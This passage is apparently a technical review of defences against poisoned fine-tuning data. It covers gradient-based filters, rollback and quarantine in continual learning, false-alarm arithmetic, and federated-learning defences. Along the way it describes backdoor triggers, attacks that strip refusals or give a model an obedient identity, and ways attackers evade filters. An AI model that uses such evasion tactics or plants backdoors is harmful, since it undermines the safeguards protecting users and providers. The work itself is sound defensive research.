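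Much of this failure comes from the automatic threshold. With the best possible threshold, one middle-layer module would have reached 95%, but finding that threshold requires knowing which examples are poisoned. The six LoRA matrices that the team tested reached at most 67%, even with the best thresholds. LoRA training computes weight gradients only for the added matrices, so a provider monitoring a LoRA job needs a separate pass over the data to find the signal.

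Zhao and colleagues think poisoned gradients spread out because the examples have to both preserve normal behaviour and encode a link between trigger and response. Answer length could be a simpler explanation. The gradient is a sum with one term per token, so an answer of T tokens has at most T nonzero singular values, and H cannot exceed log T / log 16. If only the answer counts towards the loss, as is usual in fine-tuning, an answer of six tokens can score at most 0.65, and one of 15 tokens up to 0.98. The datasets mostly have short factual answers, and every attack added a longer phrase.

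A file of long, harmless answers might therefore set off the filter. The tests on clean data don't rule this out, since they used the same four datasets. They also didn't mix kinds of data. If a customer's file contains 900 short labels and 100 long explanations, the scores could form two peaks, and the threshold between them would remove all the explanations. Benign shifts cause the same kind of false alarm with the gradient norm.

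The best threshold also varied between models, from about 0.70 for Qwen2.5 to 0.80 for Vicuna on the same dataset, so the fallback value of 0.7 will suit some models better than others.

In a further test, the attacker knew how the filter worked and diluted the poisoned examples with ordinary text. The detection rate stayed at 100%. F1 on WebQA was 72.0% to 72.6%, which corresponds to a precision of about 57% and is no worse than without dilution. Precision is low there because the scores of harmless and poisoned examples overlap. But dilution reduces the entropy only indirectly, and the paper acknowledges that an attacker who optimised the examples directly against the score might do better.

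### Scoring an example by its effect on refusals

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GradShield*, ask whether training on an example would make the model less likely to refuse. They give the aligned model a harmful request and compare its scores for two possible first words:

S(θ) = score of "I" − score of "Sure"

"I" usually opens a refusal and "Sure" a compliant answer. When S falls by 1, "Sure" becomes about 2.7 times as likely relative to "I". The harmfulness score of a training example x is

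F(x) = u(x) · ∇S(θ_0)

where θ_0 is the aligned model, ∇S is the gradient of S and u(x) is the example's gradient after any rescaling by the optimizer. One training step with learning rate η changes the weights by −η u(x), so it changes S by about −η F(x). A positive score means that the example moves the model towards compliance. A gradient that strengthens refusals gets a negative score, however large it is.

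Ideally, a provider would train the model with and without each example and compare the safety of the results, but this would take far too long. Hu and colleagues prove that, for a small learning rate, the difference in safety is approximately η times the average of F(x) over all the models reached during training and over many harmful requests. In practice they use only the starting model and one request. Scores from a single request correlated at 0.92 with the average from nine others, so the choice of request seems to matter little. They offer less evidence for using only the starting model, although the filter's results suggest this is good enough for the attacks they tried.

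### Setting the threshold with two distributions

The software fits both a single normal distribution and a mixture of two normal distributions to the scores in a file. If the mixture fits much better, the software assigns each example to one of the two groups and sets the threshold at the highest score in the lower-scoring group. Otherwise, it sets the threshold at the mean plus two standard deviations.

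The mixture is needed because harmful examples distort the average. Suppose the harmless scores have a mean of 0, the harmful ones have a mean of 6, and both have a standard deviation of 1. If 10% of the file is harmful, a threshold two standard deviations above the whole file's mean is 4.7, which catches 90% of the harmful examples. If 30% is harmful, the threshold rises to 7.7 and catches only 5% of them.

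The threshold is only a first guess, and the software can revise it:

1. Train on the complete file and test the result for safety. If it passes, release it.
2. If it fails, score every example and estimate a threshold.
3. Train a fresh copy of the aligned model on the examples below the threshold, and test it.
4. If the copy is unsafe, lower the threshold. If it is safe but does the customer's task poorly, raise the threshold. Repeat until the model passes both tests, or reject the job after a set number of attempts.

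A harmless file that passes the first test needs no extra computation beyond the test itself. If a file fails, scoring it takes about as long as one pass through the data. Hu and colleagues therefore put the overhead at 25% for a job with four passes, but this leaves out the repeated training. Training on the full file takes four passes, scoring takes about one, and retraining on the filtered file takes up to four. The total is up to about nine passes, more than twice the original job.

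### How well the filter preserves refusals

In the main experiments, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 conversation summaries and 100 harmful examples. The table gives the share of 100 harmful test requests that each model answered without a recognisable refusal. Llama Guard is Meta's open safety classifier.

| Defence | Openly harmful answers | Toxic conversations | New obedient identity |
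|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 16% | 75% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 75% | 21% | 29% |
| Llama Guard | 7% | 11% | 53% |
| 100 added safety examples | 93% | 0% | 8% |
| GradShield | 1% | 6% | 1% |

The identity examples contain nothing overtly harmful, so Llama Guard did much worse on them than on harmful answers. Adding safety examples worked better than GradShield against the toxic conversations but hardly helped against openly harmful answers. Summary quality was about the same with every defence. The filter also kept the rate at or below 5% when the harmless part of the file consisted of news classification, school mathematics or science questions, and at or below 1% on three other models.

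A single search for the threshold was enough when harmful examples made up 10% or 30% of the file. At 50%, the model answered 26% of harmful requests after one search and 1% after two. At 90%, it answered 95% after one search and 25% after two. A provider would probably prefer to reject such a file, which the procedure allows.

The team also tested whether the score depends too much on the word "Sure". When they rewrote the harmful answers to begin with "I", the filter still reduced the rate from 100% to 7%. They tested only this one change of wording, so the result is weak evidence of how well the filter would work against an attacker who designs examples to evade the score.

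The procedure relies on a trustworthy safety test, and Hu and colleagues exclude backdoors and ciphers because models attacked in these ways can pass such a test. A model with emergent misalignment might also pass, since it may still refuse harmful requests, and the procedure would then release it without filtering the fine-tuning data.

The reference model also has to be aligned. When the team computed the scores on models that had already trained on harmful data, the filter stopped working and the final models became highly harmful.

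### Filtering a million examples

Zhao's and Hu's teams worked with files of at most 5,000 examples. Reddy and colleagues built SimpleLoRIF to rank far larger datasets and applied it to Tulu 3, a public collection of 939,343 examples for training assistants. Nobody is known to have poisoned Tulu 3, so the experiment measures protection against accidental damage to safety.

For each layer, the method uses random projections to compress an example's gradient into a 32-by-32 matrix, which roughly preserves the similarities between gradients. It then approximates this matrix as the product of two vectors, u and v, and stores 64 numbers instead of 1,024. The similarity between a training example x and an unsafe response z is

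s(x, z) = Σ_ℓ (u_ℓ(x) · u_ℓ(z)) (v_ℓ(x) · v_ℓ(z))

where the sum runs over the chosen layers. Using only the last four blocks of the network lets the backward pass stop early. Processing all of Tulu 3 took 61 minutes on eight H100 processors, or about 31 milliseconds of processor time per example. The team used a model with only 0.6 billion weights for this, smaller than any of the models it later trained.

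The reference set was 43,469 unsafe responses from SafeRLHF, an existing safety dataset. Reddy and colleagues grouped these responses into clusters, scored each training example against the clusters, and removed the highest-scoring 20% of examples. They call the remaining data SafeTulu.

GCG, the attack used to test the trained models, searches for a string of text that makes a model comply when added to a harmful request. The table gives its success rate, averaged over three training runs. The judge is a language model that rates how unsafe each example's text is. The earlier gradient filter, by He and colleagues, compares each example with both harmful and safe answers.

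| Model | All of Tulu 3 | Random 20% removed | Judge | Earlier gradient filter | SafeTulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 46.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 35.3% | 30.3% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 49.0% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 9.3% | 7.0% |

SafeTulu had the lowest rate for every model. The paper's headline reduction of up to 22% is relative. For the Qwen model, the rate fell by 10.7 percentage points from 47.7%. Against ActorBreaker, which spreads a harmful request over several innocent-looking questions, the success rate fell by 3.0 to 6.7 points. These improvements are modest, and GCG still succeeded against every small model in at least 30% of cases.

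The models lost little capability. On six tests of knowledge, mathematics, programming and following instructions, the largest drop for any model was one percentage point. The Qwen model improved on all six, but its scores after training on the full dataset varied so much between runs that the gains may be due to chance. The refusal rate on harmless requests changed little for Qwen, fell by two to four points for the two Llama models and rose by 1.6 points for Olmo.

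### Useful examples that the filter removes

Removing more data did not always help. For the smaller Llama model, GCG's success rate fell steadily to 30.3% as the share removed rose to 20%, then rose to 39.0% when the share reached 40%. SimpleLoRIF has no automatic threshold, so a provider has to find a good share to remove by training and testing several models.

One reason for the reversal may be that the filter also removes safety training. At the 20% setting, it discarded about 40% of WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix, two parts of Tulu 3 that include refusals of harmful requests. One discarded example was a plain refusal to help someone share illegal pornography. Its gradient may resemble that of an unsafe answer because both concern the same subject. The earlier gradient filter should avoid this problem because it subtracts each example's similarity to safe answers. Models trained with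 that filter were still easier to attack, so protecting refusals is evidently not enough.

In six of the 11 largest parts of Tulu 3, the examples the filter removed were 20% to 40% shorter than those it kept. In three parts the lengths differed by 5% or less, and in the other two the removed examples were slightly longer. The filter also removed more examples with failed program runs and simple requests for Python functions. Reddy and colleagues stress that these are only correlations. Removing only the examples with program errors and retraining, for instance, would test whether those examples weaken safety.

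### When the signal appears only after the damage

A gradient filter can remove harmful data before fine-tuning only if the original model's gradients already distinguish it from harmless data, and for emergent misalignment they may not. Reddy and colleagues told insecure code from secure code using gradients from models that had already trained on insecure code. When they repeated the measurement on the original models, the AUROC was close to chance (0.431 for Mistral and 0.552 for Qwen), so a filter run before training would have missed most of the difference.

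The method could still help after an attack. A provider that discovers a misaligned model could use its harmful answers and gradients to find the examples responsible, delete them to avoid replaying harmful data, then restore an earlier checkpoint and train again. The harmful answers should preferably come from the same model, because the AUROC for the misaligned Qwen model fell from 0.604 to 0.247 when the team used Mistral's answers instead. An AUROC below 0.5 means the ranking is mostly backwards, so the provider would delete secure examples more often than insecure ones.

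### What each filter needs to know about the attack

| Method | What the provider supplies | Threshold | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradSentry | No examples of the attack | Lowest point between two groups of scores | Backdoors that add a fixed phrase |
| GradShield | One harmful request, two opening words and a safety test | Fitted distributions, then a search | Harmful answers and a new identity |
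| SimpleLoRIF | A large set of unsafe responses | A chosen share of the data | Ordinary data that weakens safety |

GradSentry requires the least from the provider but relies on the strongest assumptions about how an attack affects the gradient. The experiments don't indicate how it would score openly harmful answers, which have no trigger or fixed phrase. GradShield can catch varied attacks as long as they weaken refusals. SimpleLoRIF could in principle screen for other kinds of harm with a different set of reference responses, but the provider has to anticipate those harms.

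Not every filter needs a gradient. *DataShield* (2026) measures how far an example shifts the model's internal activations along a direction associated with compliance.

### Filtering compared with rewinding

If a filter removes a harmful example before training, the example never affects the weights or the optimizer state. The provider doesn't have to choose a checkpoint or discard harmless training, and the example can't come back in a later pass. A false alarm also does less damage than it would with rollback. On WebQA, Zhao's team filtered out about 9% of the harmless examples, and the model's accuracy was at most 1.7 points below that of a model trained on unfiltered data. In a job of 1,000 steps, a monitor that wrongly flagged 9% of harmless steps would trigger about 90 rollbacks.

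GradShield has only part of this advantage, because the provider trains on the whole file before deciding whether to filter it. If the trained model fails the safety test, the provider discards it and starts again from the aligned model, which amounts to rolling back the entire job. Scoring and filtering every file first would avoid this, but it would add a pass to every job and remove some harmless data. If the scores of a harmless file followed a normal distribution, the two-standard-deviation rule would remove about 2% of its examples.

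Filters also have to be very accurate when the attacker can supply many examples. A filter that catches 99% of 1,000 harmful examples misses ten, and ten identity examples were enough to break a model in work that Egler and colleagues cite. The provider therefore still has to test the finished model and keep the original weights. If a developer finds harmful data only after a model has trained on it, deleting the data from the file does not repair the weights.

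## Undoing a whole task in continual learning

Filters miss some harmful data, so a developer also needs a way to undo training. In continual learning, a model trains on a series of datasets, called tasks, and the end of each task is a natural place to save a checkpoint. *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-free Continual Learning* (Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing the model after every task and rolling back the whole task if the model fails. The defence combines detection with rollback against a deliberate attack, but the models are image classifiers and the detector measures internal activations instead of gradients.

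Comparing the model before and after a whole task measures the combined effect of all the small changes in between, so it can catch slow damage that a controller testing each update would accept.

### The harm from one corrupted task

Training on a new task tends to overwrite what a model learned from earlier ones. Some methods prevent this by storing old examples and mixing them into later training. Pawlak and colleagues mainly study methods that store no old examples. One of these, Learning without Forgetting (LwF), penalises the model for changing the outputs it gave before the new task.

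The attacker controls the data for one task and cannot see the model or any other task. They try to make the model inaccurate by using ordinary image effects such as blur. In what this section calls the full attack, they blur every image in the task. In the partial attack, they blur every image in half of the task's classes.

The table gives accuracy on clean test images at the end of training. The dataset is CIFAR-10, split into five tasks of two classes each, and the attacker corrupts the third task.

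| Training | Attack | Earlier tasks | Poisoned task | Later tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All data together | None | 93.4% | 93.6% | 92.4% | 93.1% |
| All data together | Full | 94.1% | 0.1% | 93.1% | 74.9% |
| All data together | Partial | 93.8% | 46.2% | 92.7% | 83.8% |
| One task at a time (LwF) | None | 62.3% | 50.2% | 63.9% | 60.5% |
| One task at a time (LwF) | Full | 59.1% | 39.9% | 65.4% | 57.8% |
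| One task at a time (LwF) | Partial | 43.8% | 41.9% | 50.2% | 46.0% |

When the model trained on all the data together, the damage stayed within the poisoned classes. When it trained on one task at a time, the partial attack also lowered performance by 18.5 points on earlier tasks and 13.7 on later ones. The partial attack did more harm than the full attack, even though it corrupted half as many images. Pawlak and colleagues suspect that the model learns to treat blur as a sign of certain classes, and that this false clue interferes with later learning.

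On CIFAR-100, average accuracy fell from 48.8% to 39.1% under the full attack and 39.9% under the partial one. Accuracy on the earlier tasks fell from about 31% to 17% under the full attack and 24% under the partial one.

Unlike many attacks on language models, this one needs a lot of corrupted data. Blurring 80% of the images in the chosen classes was much less effective than blurring all of them. With 2,000 old examples stored in memory, one poisoned task barely affected the others, though this assumes that the stored examples are clean.

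### Why accuracy does not reveal the attack

A developer would normally notice bad training data from poor accuracy on a validation set, a portion of the data held back from training. In continual learning, that portion usually comes from the new task, so the attacker has corrupted it too. A model trained on blurred images does reasonably well on blurred validation images. Its accuracy drops only on clean images, which the developer doesn't have. The developer also doesn't know how accurate the model should be on a task it has never seen.

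An attacker who knows more can hide the damage better. *Data Poisoning Attack Aiming the Vulnerability of Continual Learning* (2022) describes an attacker who has the current model and the data for every task. They alter the new task's data only slightly, so that the model learns the new task well but forgets one chosen earlier task.

### Measuring how far the model moved

The defence works as follows:

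1. Save the current weights.
2. Train on the new task.
3. Run examples through the old and new versions of the model, average the activations in each layer, and measure the distance v_ℓ between the two averages for layer ℓ.
4. Add up the distances layer by layer and convert the running total into an angle.
5. If the angle exceeds a threshold, restore the saved weights and skip the task.

The angle is the slope of a line on a graph. Write c_ℓ for the total distance up to layer ℓ, plot it against the layer number, and draw a straight line from the first point to the last. If there are L layers, one unit apart, the line's angle α above the horizontal satisfies

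tan α = (c_L − c_1) / (L − 1) = (v_2 + … + v_L) / (L − 1)

So the angle depends only on the average movement of the layers after the first. If four layers move by 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the average of the last three is 0.6 and the angle is 31°. If those three move twice as far, the angle is 50°.

To set the threshold, the software trains several times, with different random seeds, on an early task that the developer assumes is clean. The main version uses the largest angle from these runs. This task has to resemble the later ones, so Pawlak and colleagues used the second CIFAR-100 task, because the first had 50 classes and the others had ten.

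This measure seems unlikely to work on language models. It reflects how far the activations moved but not in which direction, and Nghiem and colleagues found that distance alone was a poor way to distinguish safe training from dangerous training. A backdoor might also barely change the averages if few examples contained its trigger.

### Counting the false alarms

Pawlak and colleagues describe their test set as 92% clean tasks and 8% poisoned ones, so a detector that never raised an alarm would classify 92% of tasks correctly. Their detector classified 92.3% correctly when the poisoned tasks used the full attack, and it caught 80% of the poisoned tasks. For the partial attack, it classified 86.2% correctly and caught 60% of the poisoned tasks.

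These figures are enough to calculate the false positive rate f. For the full attack,

0.923 = 0.92 (1 − f) + 0.08 × 0.80

which gives f = 6.6%. The same calculation for the partial attack gives 11.5%. Precision would then be 51% and 31%, so about half of the rollbacks in one case and two thirds in the other would discard harmless tasks.

But something is wrong with these rates, because the threshold does not depend on the attack, so the same clean tasks should produce the same number of false alarms in both tests. The paper's appendix reports that the detector correctly passed 97.8% of clean tasks, a false positive rate of 2.2%. Its percentages fit a test set of 45 clean and 20 poisoned tasks, or 69% and 31%. With one false alarm, catching 16 attacks gives 60 correct answers out of 65 (92.3%), and catching 12 gives 56 (86.2%). The stated mix of 92% and 8% therefore appears to be a mistake,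 and the detector did better than the first calculation implies, since never raising an alarm would score only 69%.

This comparison of thresholds uses counts calculated from the appendix's percentages. The interquartile range is the spread of the middle half of the reference angles.

| Threshold | False alarms (of 45) | Full attacks caught (of 20) | Partial attacks caught (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
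| Largest angle plus interquartile range | 0 | 16 | 4 |
| Largest angle | 1 | 16 | 12 |
| 90th percentile | 1 | 17 | 14 |
| Largest angle minus interquartile range | 4 | 19 | 14 |
| 75th percentile | 9 | 19 | 16 |

If 8% of tasks were poisoned, a false positive rate of 2.2% would give a precision of 76% for the full attack and 70% for the partial one. But that rate is based on only one false alarm in 45 tasks, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.06% to 12%, which includes the 11.5% from the first calculation. The clean tasks also all came from one collection of small photographs. Each task brought new classes, so the test included mild benign shifts, but none as large as a new language would be for a chatbot.

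### One attack in 1,000 jobs

Attacks probably make up much less than 8% of jobs at a fine-tuning service. Suppose 100 of 100,000 jobs are attacks, and the detector catches 80% of attacks and wrongly flags 2.2% of harmless jobs. It then catches 80 attacks and flags about 2,220 harmless jobs, so its precision is 3.5%. If it catches only 60% of attacks, its precision falls to 2.6%. The less favourable rates from the first calculation would give precisions of 1.2% and 0.5%.

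People tend to overlook how much precision depends on how common attacks are. This mistake is called the base-rate fallacy. Stefan Axelsson applied the idea to detecting computer intrusions in 2000, and *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) argues that researchers in that field still lack a clear idea of how low a false positive rate has to be.

At a detection rate of 80%, half of this service's alarms would be genuine if the false positive rate were 0.08%, or one in 1,250 harmless jobs. To show with 95% confidence that a detector's false positive rate is that low, a provider would have to run it on about 3,750 independent harmless jobs without a false alarm, so 45 jobs are far too few.

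### The cost of each mistake

Low precision does not by itself make automatic rollback a bad policy, because a missed attack may cost far more than a needless rollback. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) counts both the running cost of a detector and the damage from the attacks it misses. If a correct rollback prevents all of an attack's damage, automatic rollback is worthwhile when

cost of a missed attack / cost of a wrong rollback > false alarms per caught attack

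In the example with 80% detection, the right-hand side is 2,220/80, or about 28. A provider might well accept that ratio if the alternative is releasing a model that helps people make weapons. It would be harder to justify if the attack only made a model somewhat less accurate.

In the CIFAR-10 experiment, mistaken rollbacks and missed attacks are much closer in the harm they do. If the developer skips the third task and the other four end up as accurate as in the clean run, average accuracy over all five tasks is about 50.5%, because the model has not learned the skipped classes. That is higher than the 46.0% under the partial attack but lower than the 57.8% under the full attack, where the model still learns something useful from the blurred images. Rolling back a clean task by mistake therefore lowers the average by 10 points, compared with 14.5 points for missing a partial attack and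 2.7 for missing a full one. By this measure, even a correct rollback can do more harm than good unless the developer can get a clean copy of the data.

False alarms also don't fall on customers at random, because the detector is likely to reject the same unusual dataset on every attempt.

### Which of two tasks was poisoned?

A large change in the weights can also come from a harmless task that is repairing earlier damage. Rolling back that task would restore the damage, as with the gradient spike that Rao and colleagues saw when their data switched from risky to safe. Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, designed a score to deal with this. It combines the last two changes in the weights:

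d_t = ‖D_1 (w_t − w_{t−1}) − D_2 (w_{t−1} − w_{t−2})‖

Here w_t is the vector of weights after task t. The matrices D_1 and D_2 are chosen so that the effect of the older weights w_{t−2} cancels out.

A model with one weight illustrates the cancellation. Suppose the correct value is 0, each task moves the weight halfway to the value that best fits its data, and earlier attacks have left the weight at 8. Two clean tasks move it to 4 and then to 2, so the changes are −4 and −2. With D_1 = 2 and D_2 = 1, the score is |2 × (−2) − (−4)| = 0, even though the weight moved from 8 to 2. If the second task's data is poisoned so that its best value is 6, the weight goes from 4 to 5 and the score is |2 × 1 − (−4)| = 6. If the first task is poisoned this way instead, the weight goes from 8 to 7 and then to 3.5, and the score is again 6.

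The score therefore shows that one of the two tasks was attacked but not which one, and Hu and Duan's algorithm discards both. When attacks are isolated, the algorithm would discard one harmless task for every poisoned one, even with perfect detection.

In the experiments, the alarm fired when the score exceeded 2.5 times the mean of the previous five. The attacker poisoned 10 of 100 tasks, and the detector caught all 10 on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-100, accuracy stayed close to that of a run without attacks. However, each task was a random 500-image slice of the same dataset, so the test contained no benign shifts. The CIFAR-100 attack was also crude, adding 10 to each of the 768 numbers describing an image. According to the appendix, the software went back only to the checkpoint before the current task, so the experiments may not have tested the rule of discarding two.

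Hu and Duan also prove that a defence that works by limiting how far each task can move the weights cannot be guaranteed to succeed against an attacker who keeps shifting the data in a fixed share of tasks. Suppose a model has to learn a value that is really 10, and an attacker adds 3 to the labels in every task. A model that learns from the labels ends up at 13, and a model whose weights are held still keeps whatever error it started with. The data would look exactly the same if the true value were 13 and nobody had attacked, so a developer would need outside evidence, such as a set of trusted examples, to tell the two cases apart.

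If the number of attacks stays fixed as tasks accumulate, recovery is possible. For a linear model, Hu and Duan derive a threshold that has a probability of at most ε of raising any false alarm over T tasks. With K poisoned tasks, the remaining error is at most proportional to K²/(εT). Reducing ε from 10% to 1% raises the threshold by a factor of about 3.2, which lets larger attacks go undetected and makes this bound ten times larger.

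### When the reference is poisoned

Both detectors need a clean standard of comparison. Pawlak and colleagues take theirs from an early task. If an attacker corrupts that task, the damage stays in the model because the defence never tests the reference task. The reference angle is also likely to be too large. If it is 50° when it should be 31°, a later attack that produces an angle of 45° will pass. Pawlak and colleagues assume that the attacker can corrupt only one task, which rules out the later attack, but that task could still be the reference. They also found that poisoning the first task in the sequence did the most harm.

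A moving average recovers eventually but has a similar weakness. In Hu and Duan's method, if four of the last five scores were 1 and the other was 6, the mean is 2 and the next score has to reach 5 to set off the alarm, instead of the 2.5 needed if all five were 1. Leaving flagged scores out of the average would prevent this, but the detector could then keep rejecting a lasting benign shift.

A reference built from the developer's own trusted data would be safer, but it would have to match the size and type of the tasks being tested. If the developer discovers an attack several tasks late, they also need a checkpoint older than the one saved before the latest task.

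### Quarantine instead of rollback

After an alarm, the provider can keep the old model in service and set the new weights and data aside for someone to examine, instead of rolling back immediately. A false alarm then delays the customer's job and takes some of the reviewer's time, but the job isn't lost.

*Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) supports this approach with evidence from malicious command detection. It reports far more false positives than expected because malicious commands were so rare. It concludes that having analysts sort through extra alarms is better than lowering the false positive rate and risking missed attacks. That argument holds only if someone reviews the alarms, which doesn't happen when an alarm triggers an automatic rollback.

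In the example of 100,000 jobs, reviewers would have 2,300 alarms to examine. At an hour each, they would spend about 29 hours for every attack found. This is a lot of work, but a flagged job is 35 times as likely to be an attack as a job picked at random. A second automatic test could shorten the queue. If it caught 90% of the flagged attacks and wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless jobs, reviewers would be left with 72 attacks and about 22 false alarms. This assumes that the two tests make independent mistakes. That is optimistic, because unusual data may well cause errors in both.

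Quarantine is simple for separate customer jobs, because each starts from the same aligned model and can wait for review. In continual learning, the next task may arrive before the review is over. If the developer trains on it from the weights saved before the quarantined task, and the reviewer then clears that task, neither set of weights has been trained on both tasks. The developer has to train on the cleared data again, starting from the weights trained on the newer task, so it must store the cleared data until the review ends.

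## Recovering a jointly trained model from malicious participants

In federated learning, the server receives several contributions at once and can compare them with one another, whereas a developer in continual learning can only compare a suspicious task with earlier ones. In each round, some or all participants train the current shared model. The server then averages their updates (the resulting changes in the weights), usually counting updates from participants with more examples more heavily, and adds the average to the shared model.

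All the updates in a round start from the same weights, so the gradual drift in gradient norms that complicates alarms on a single training job affects all participants alike. The server also doesn't need a clean start to the run, provided that most participants are honest. The main difficulty is that honest participants hold different data. If one hospital writes its notes in Polish and the others use English, the Polish hospital will send unusual updates even if it is honest.

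### Limiting the size of each update

Averaging dilutes one attacker's update, just as it dilutes one harmful example in a batch. The attacker can compensate by sending a much larger update, so one defence is to limit the size of updates. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues tested this defence, called norm bounding, in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019). The server clips each participant's update to a maximum norm M before averaging, so one huge update doesn't shrink everyone else's contribution.

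The test used handwritten digits from 3,383 people, with 30 participants per round. One attacker took part in every round and tried to make the model read certain people's 7s as 1s. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates had a norm below 2. Setting the norm limit M to 3 stopped the attack with almost no loss of accuracy on the other digits. A limit of 5 stopped it only when the server also added a little random noise.

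Norm bounding limits how far each attacker can move the model in a round. It doesn't identify attackers, because Sun and colleagues assumed that an attacker knows M and stays within it. When M is 3 and all 30 updates count equally, the limit is 3/30 = 0.1 per round, so an attacker who always pushed in the same direction could still contribute a total movement of 6 over 60 rounds.

In this test, some honest participants had correctly labelled examples of the targeted 7s, so they could counteract the attack. Honest participants who fine-tune a chat model on ordinary conversations may have few examples of refusals, so they might do little to counteract a slow attack on the model's safeguards.

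### Recognising harmful LoRA updates

*Safe-FedLLM* (Tao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on language models with ten participants, who held 500 examples each. In each of 100 rounds, three participants chosen at random trained a LoRA adapter. Honest participants trained on ordinary chat conversations, and attackers trained on harmful answers.

The table gives the share of answers to harmful requests that a pattern-matching test rated safe. Three of the ten participants were attackers in every row except the first. Trimmed mean discards the extreme values for each weight before averaging. Multi-Krum keeps the updates that lie closest to their neighbours. FLAME groups updates by direction, clips them and adds noise. DnC removes updates that stand out along the main direction of variation.

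| Defence | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging, no attackers | 90.8% | 97.7% |
| Plain averaging | 51.7% | 60.8% |
| Trimmed mean | 51.5% | 60.4% |
| Multi-Krum | 60.2% | 72.9% |
| FLAME | 52.5% | 77.9% |
| DnC | 60.0% | 80.6% |
| Safe-FedLLM, step version | 88.9% | 70.4% |
| Safe-FedLLM, client version | 84.4% | 69.0% |
| Safe-FedLLM, shadow version | 91.9% | 97.9% |

Tao and colleagues conclude that traditional statistical defences fail on LoRA updates. That conclusion is fair for the Llama model but too strong for the Qwen model, where DnC recovered about half of the lost safety and two of the three versions of their own method did worse than Multi-Krum.

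Their method relies on a simple classifier. LoRA represents the change to each weight matrix as the product of two small matrices, A and B. The classifier joins the changes in the B matrices of the model's first layer into one long vector x and computes

s = σ(a · x/‖x‖ + c)

where a and c are learned values and σ converts the result into a probability. It flags an update if s is at least 0.8. Dividing x by its length removes the norm and leaves only the direction, which was also the more informative measure in Bao and colleagues' work on weight changes.

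The server uses the classifier's results to reduce a suspicious participant's weight in the average. The step version classifies the adapter after each of the ten local training steps, and the client version mainly uses the final update from each round. The shadow version has participants train a second adapter only for inspection. If the classifier flags a share ρ of that adapter's training steps, the participant's weight is multiplied by (1 − ρ)^7, so two flagged steps out of ten reduce it to 21% of its original value. If the average weight in a round falls below 0.2, the server skips the round and keeps the old model.

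With the Llama model, the shadow version caught at least 99.3% of malicious samples and wrongly flagged at most 0.6% of honest ones, for attacker shares between 20% and 50%. The other two versions caught at least 97% of malicious samples but wrongly flagged 2.5% to 18.3% of honest ones.

These results are good, but the test conditions were favourable. The team trained the classifier on labelled updates based on the same four datasets used in the tests, although it removed overlapping examples, so the results don't show how well the classifier would recognise a new kind of attack. The classifier also needs retraining for each base model, and every participant has to start LoRA from the same random values.

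The shadow version has a more basic weakness because the participants train the inspection adapter themselves. The defence relies on them to train it on the same data as the real adapter, which an attacker has no reason to do.

The step and client versions became less precise as the shared model changed, so the team fixed each participant's weight after round 20. As a result, these versions can't respond to a participant who turns malicious after that round.

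### Detecting attackers without labelled examples

A server can look for groups of similar updates even if it has no examples of an attack. *FedGraph* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a filter based on the observation that attackers with a shared goal send similar updates, while honest participants' updates vary more.

The filter builds a graph with one point for each participant and links two participants if the cosine similarity of their updates exceeds 0.8. It then describes each participant with three numbers: how many links they have, how often they lie on the shortest path between two others, and how close they are to everyone else in the graph. A clustering algorithm groups participants with similar numbers, and the filter excludes anyone outside the majority group from the average.

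In one of the paper's examples, four attackers were all linked to one another, and six honest participants had no links. The honest participants' updates all differed, but their descriptions were identical, so they formed the majority group. A filter that selected the tightest cluster of updates would have kept the attackers instead.

The tests had ten participants, up to four of whom were attackers who planted backdoors. In one set of tests, the backdoor made a Llama-2 chat model respond to a trigger with insults. With plain averaging, the five attacks succeeded on 44% to 92% of triggered prompts, but none succeeded with the filter. The filter caught 95.5% of malicious updates and wrongly flagged 2.3% of honest ones, whereas FLAME caught about a fifth of malicious updates and wrongly flagged half of the honest ones.

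Detection was less accurate when participants held very different data. With the most uneven split, the average detection rate was 85.3% and the average false positive rate was 5.0%. For one attack, a trigger that mentions the current year, the rates were 56.3% and 15.0%. The split was based only on text length, so a mixture of languages or tasks could be harder still. Perfectly even data did not give the best results either, with average rates of 91.8% and 3.0%, perhaps because honest updates resembled one another more.

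A lone attacker's updates have no accomplices' updates to resemble, and the filter caught only 30% to 40% of them. Chen and colleagues point out that a lone attack is also weaker. Under plain averaging, lone attacks had a mean success rate of about 10%, although one reached 37%.

*FedLNS* (Li, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses a much smaller part of each update. A language model contains many normalisation layers, which rescale its internal activations using a few trainable weights. The changes in those weights form a participant's signature. The server stores each participant's latest signature and computes the median and typical spread for every weight. It then tests whether the current participants fit better as one group or two. If two fit better, it keeps the group closer to the median.

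The experiments used 200 participants, with 20 chosen at random in each round, and trained small models from scratch. The attackers, 40% of the participants, replaced every token the model was meant to predict with a random one. The results are in perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better. Differences between participants' data did little harm to the filtered GPT-style model, whose perplexity was 1,282 with similar data and 1,287 with different data. The best competing defence scored 1,450 and 1,580, respectively.

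Norm bounding did badly against this attack. With similar data, raising the share of attackers from zero to 40% increased perplexity by 48% under norm bounding, 28% under plain averaging and 3% with the signature filter.

These results are weak evidence about attacks on aligned models. Random targets are a crude attack, and a perplexity near 1,300 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 1,300 equally likely tokens. Li and colleagues also exclude attackers who imitate honest signatures. Standard LoRA training leaves the normalisation weights fixed, so there would be no signature to examine unless the participants also trained those weights.

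### Rebuilding the model

Detectors often need many updates before they can identify an attacker with confidence, and by then the attacker has already changed the shared model. Excluding the attacker from later rounds does not undo those changes. The simplest complete remedy is to return to the initial model and retrain with only the honest participants, but this requires repeating every round.

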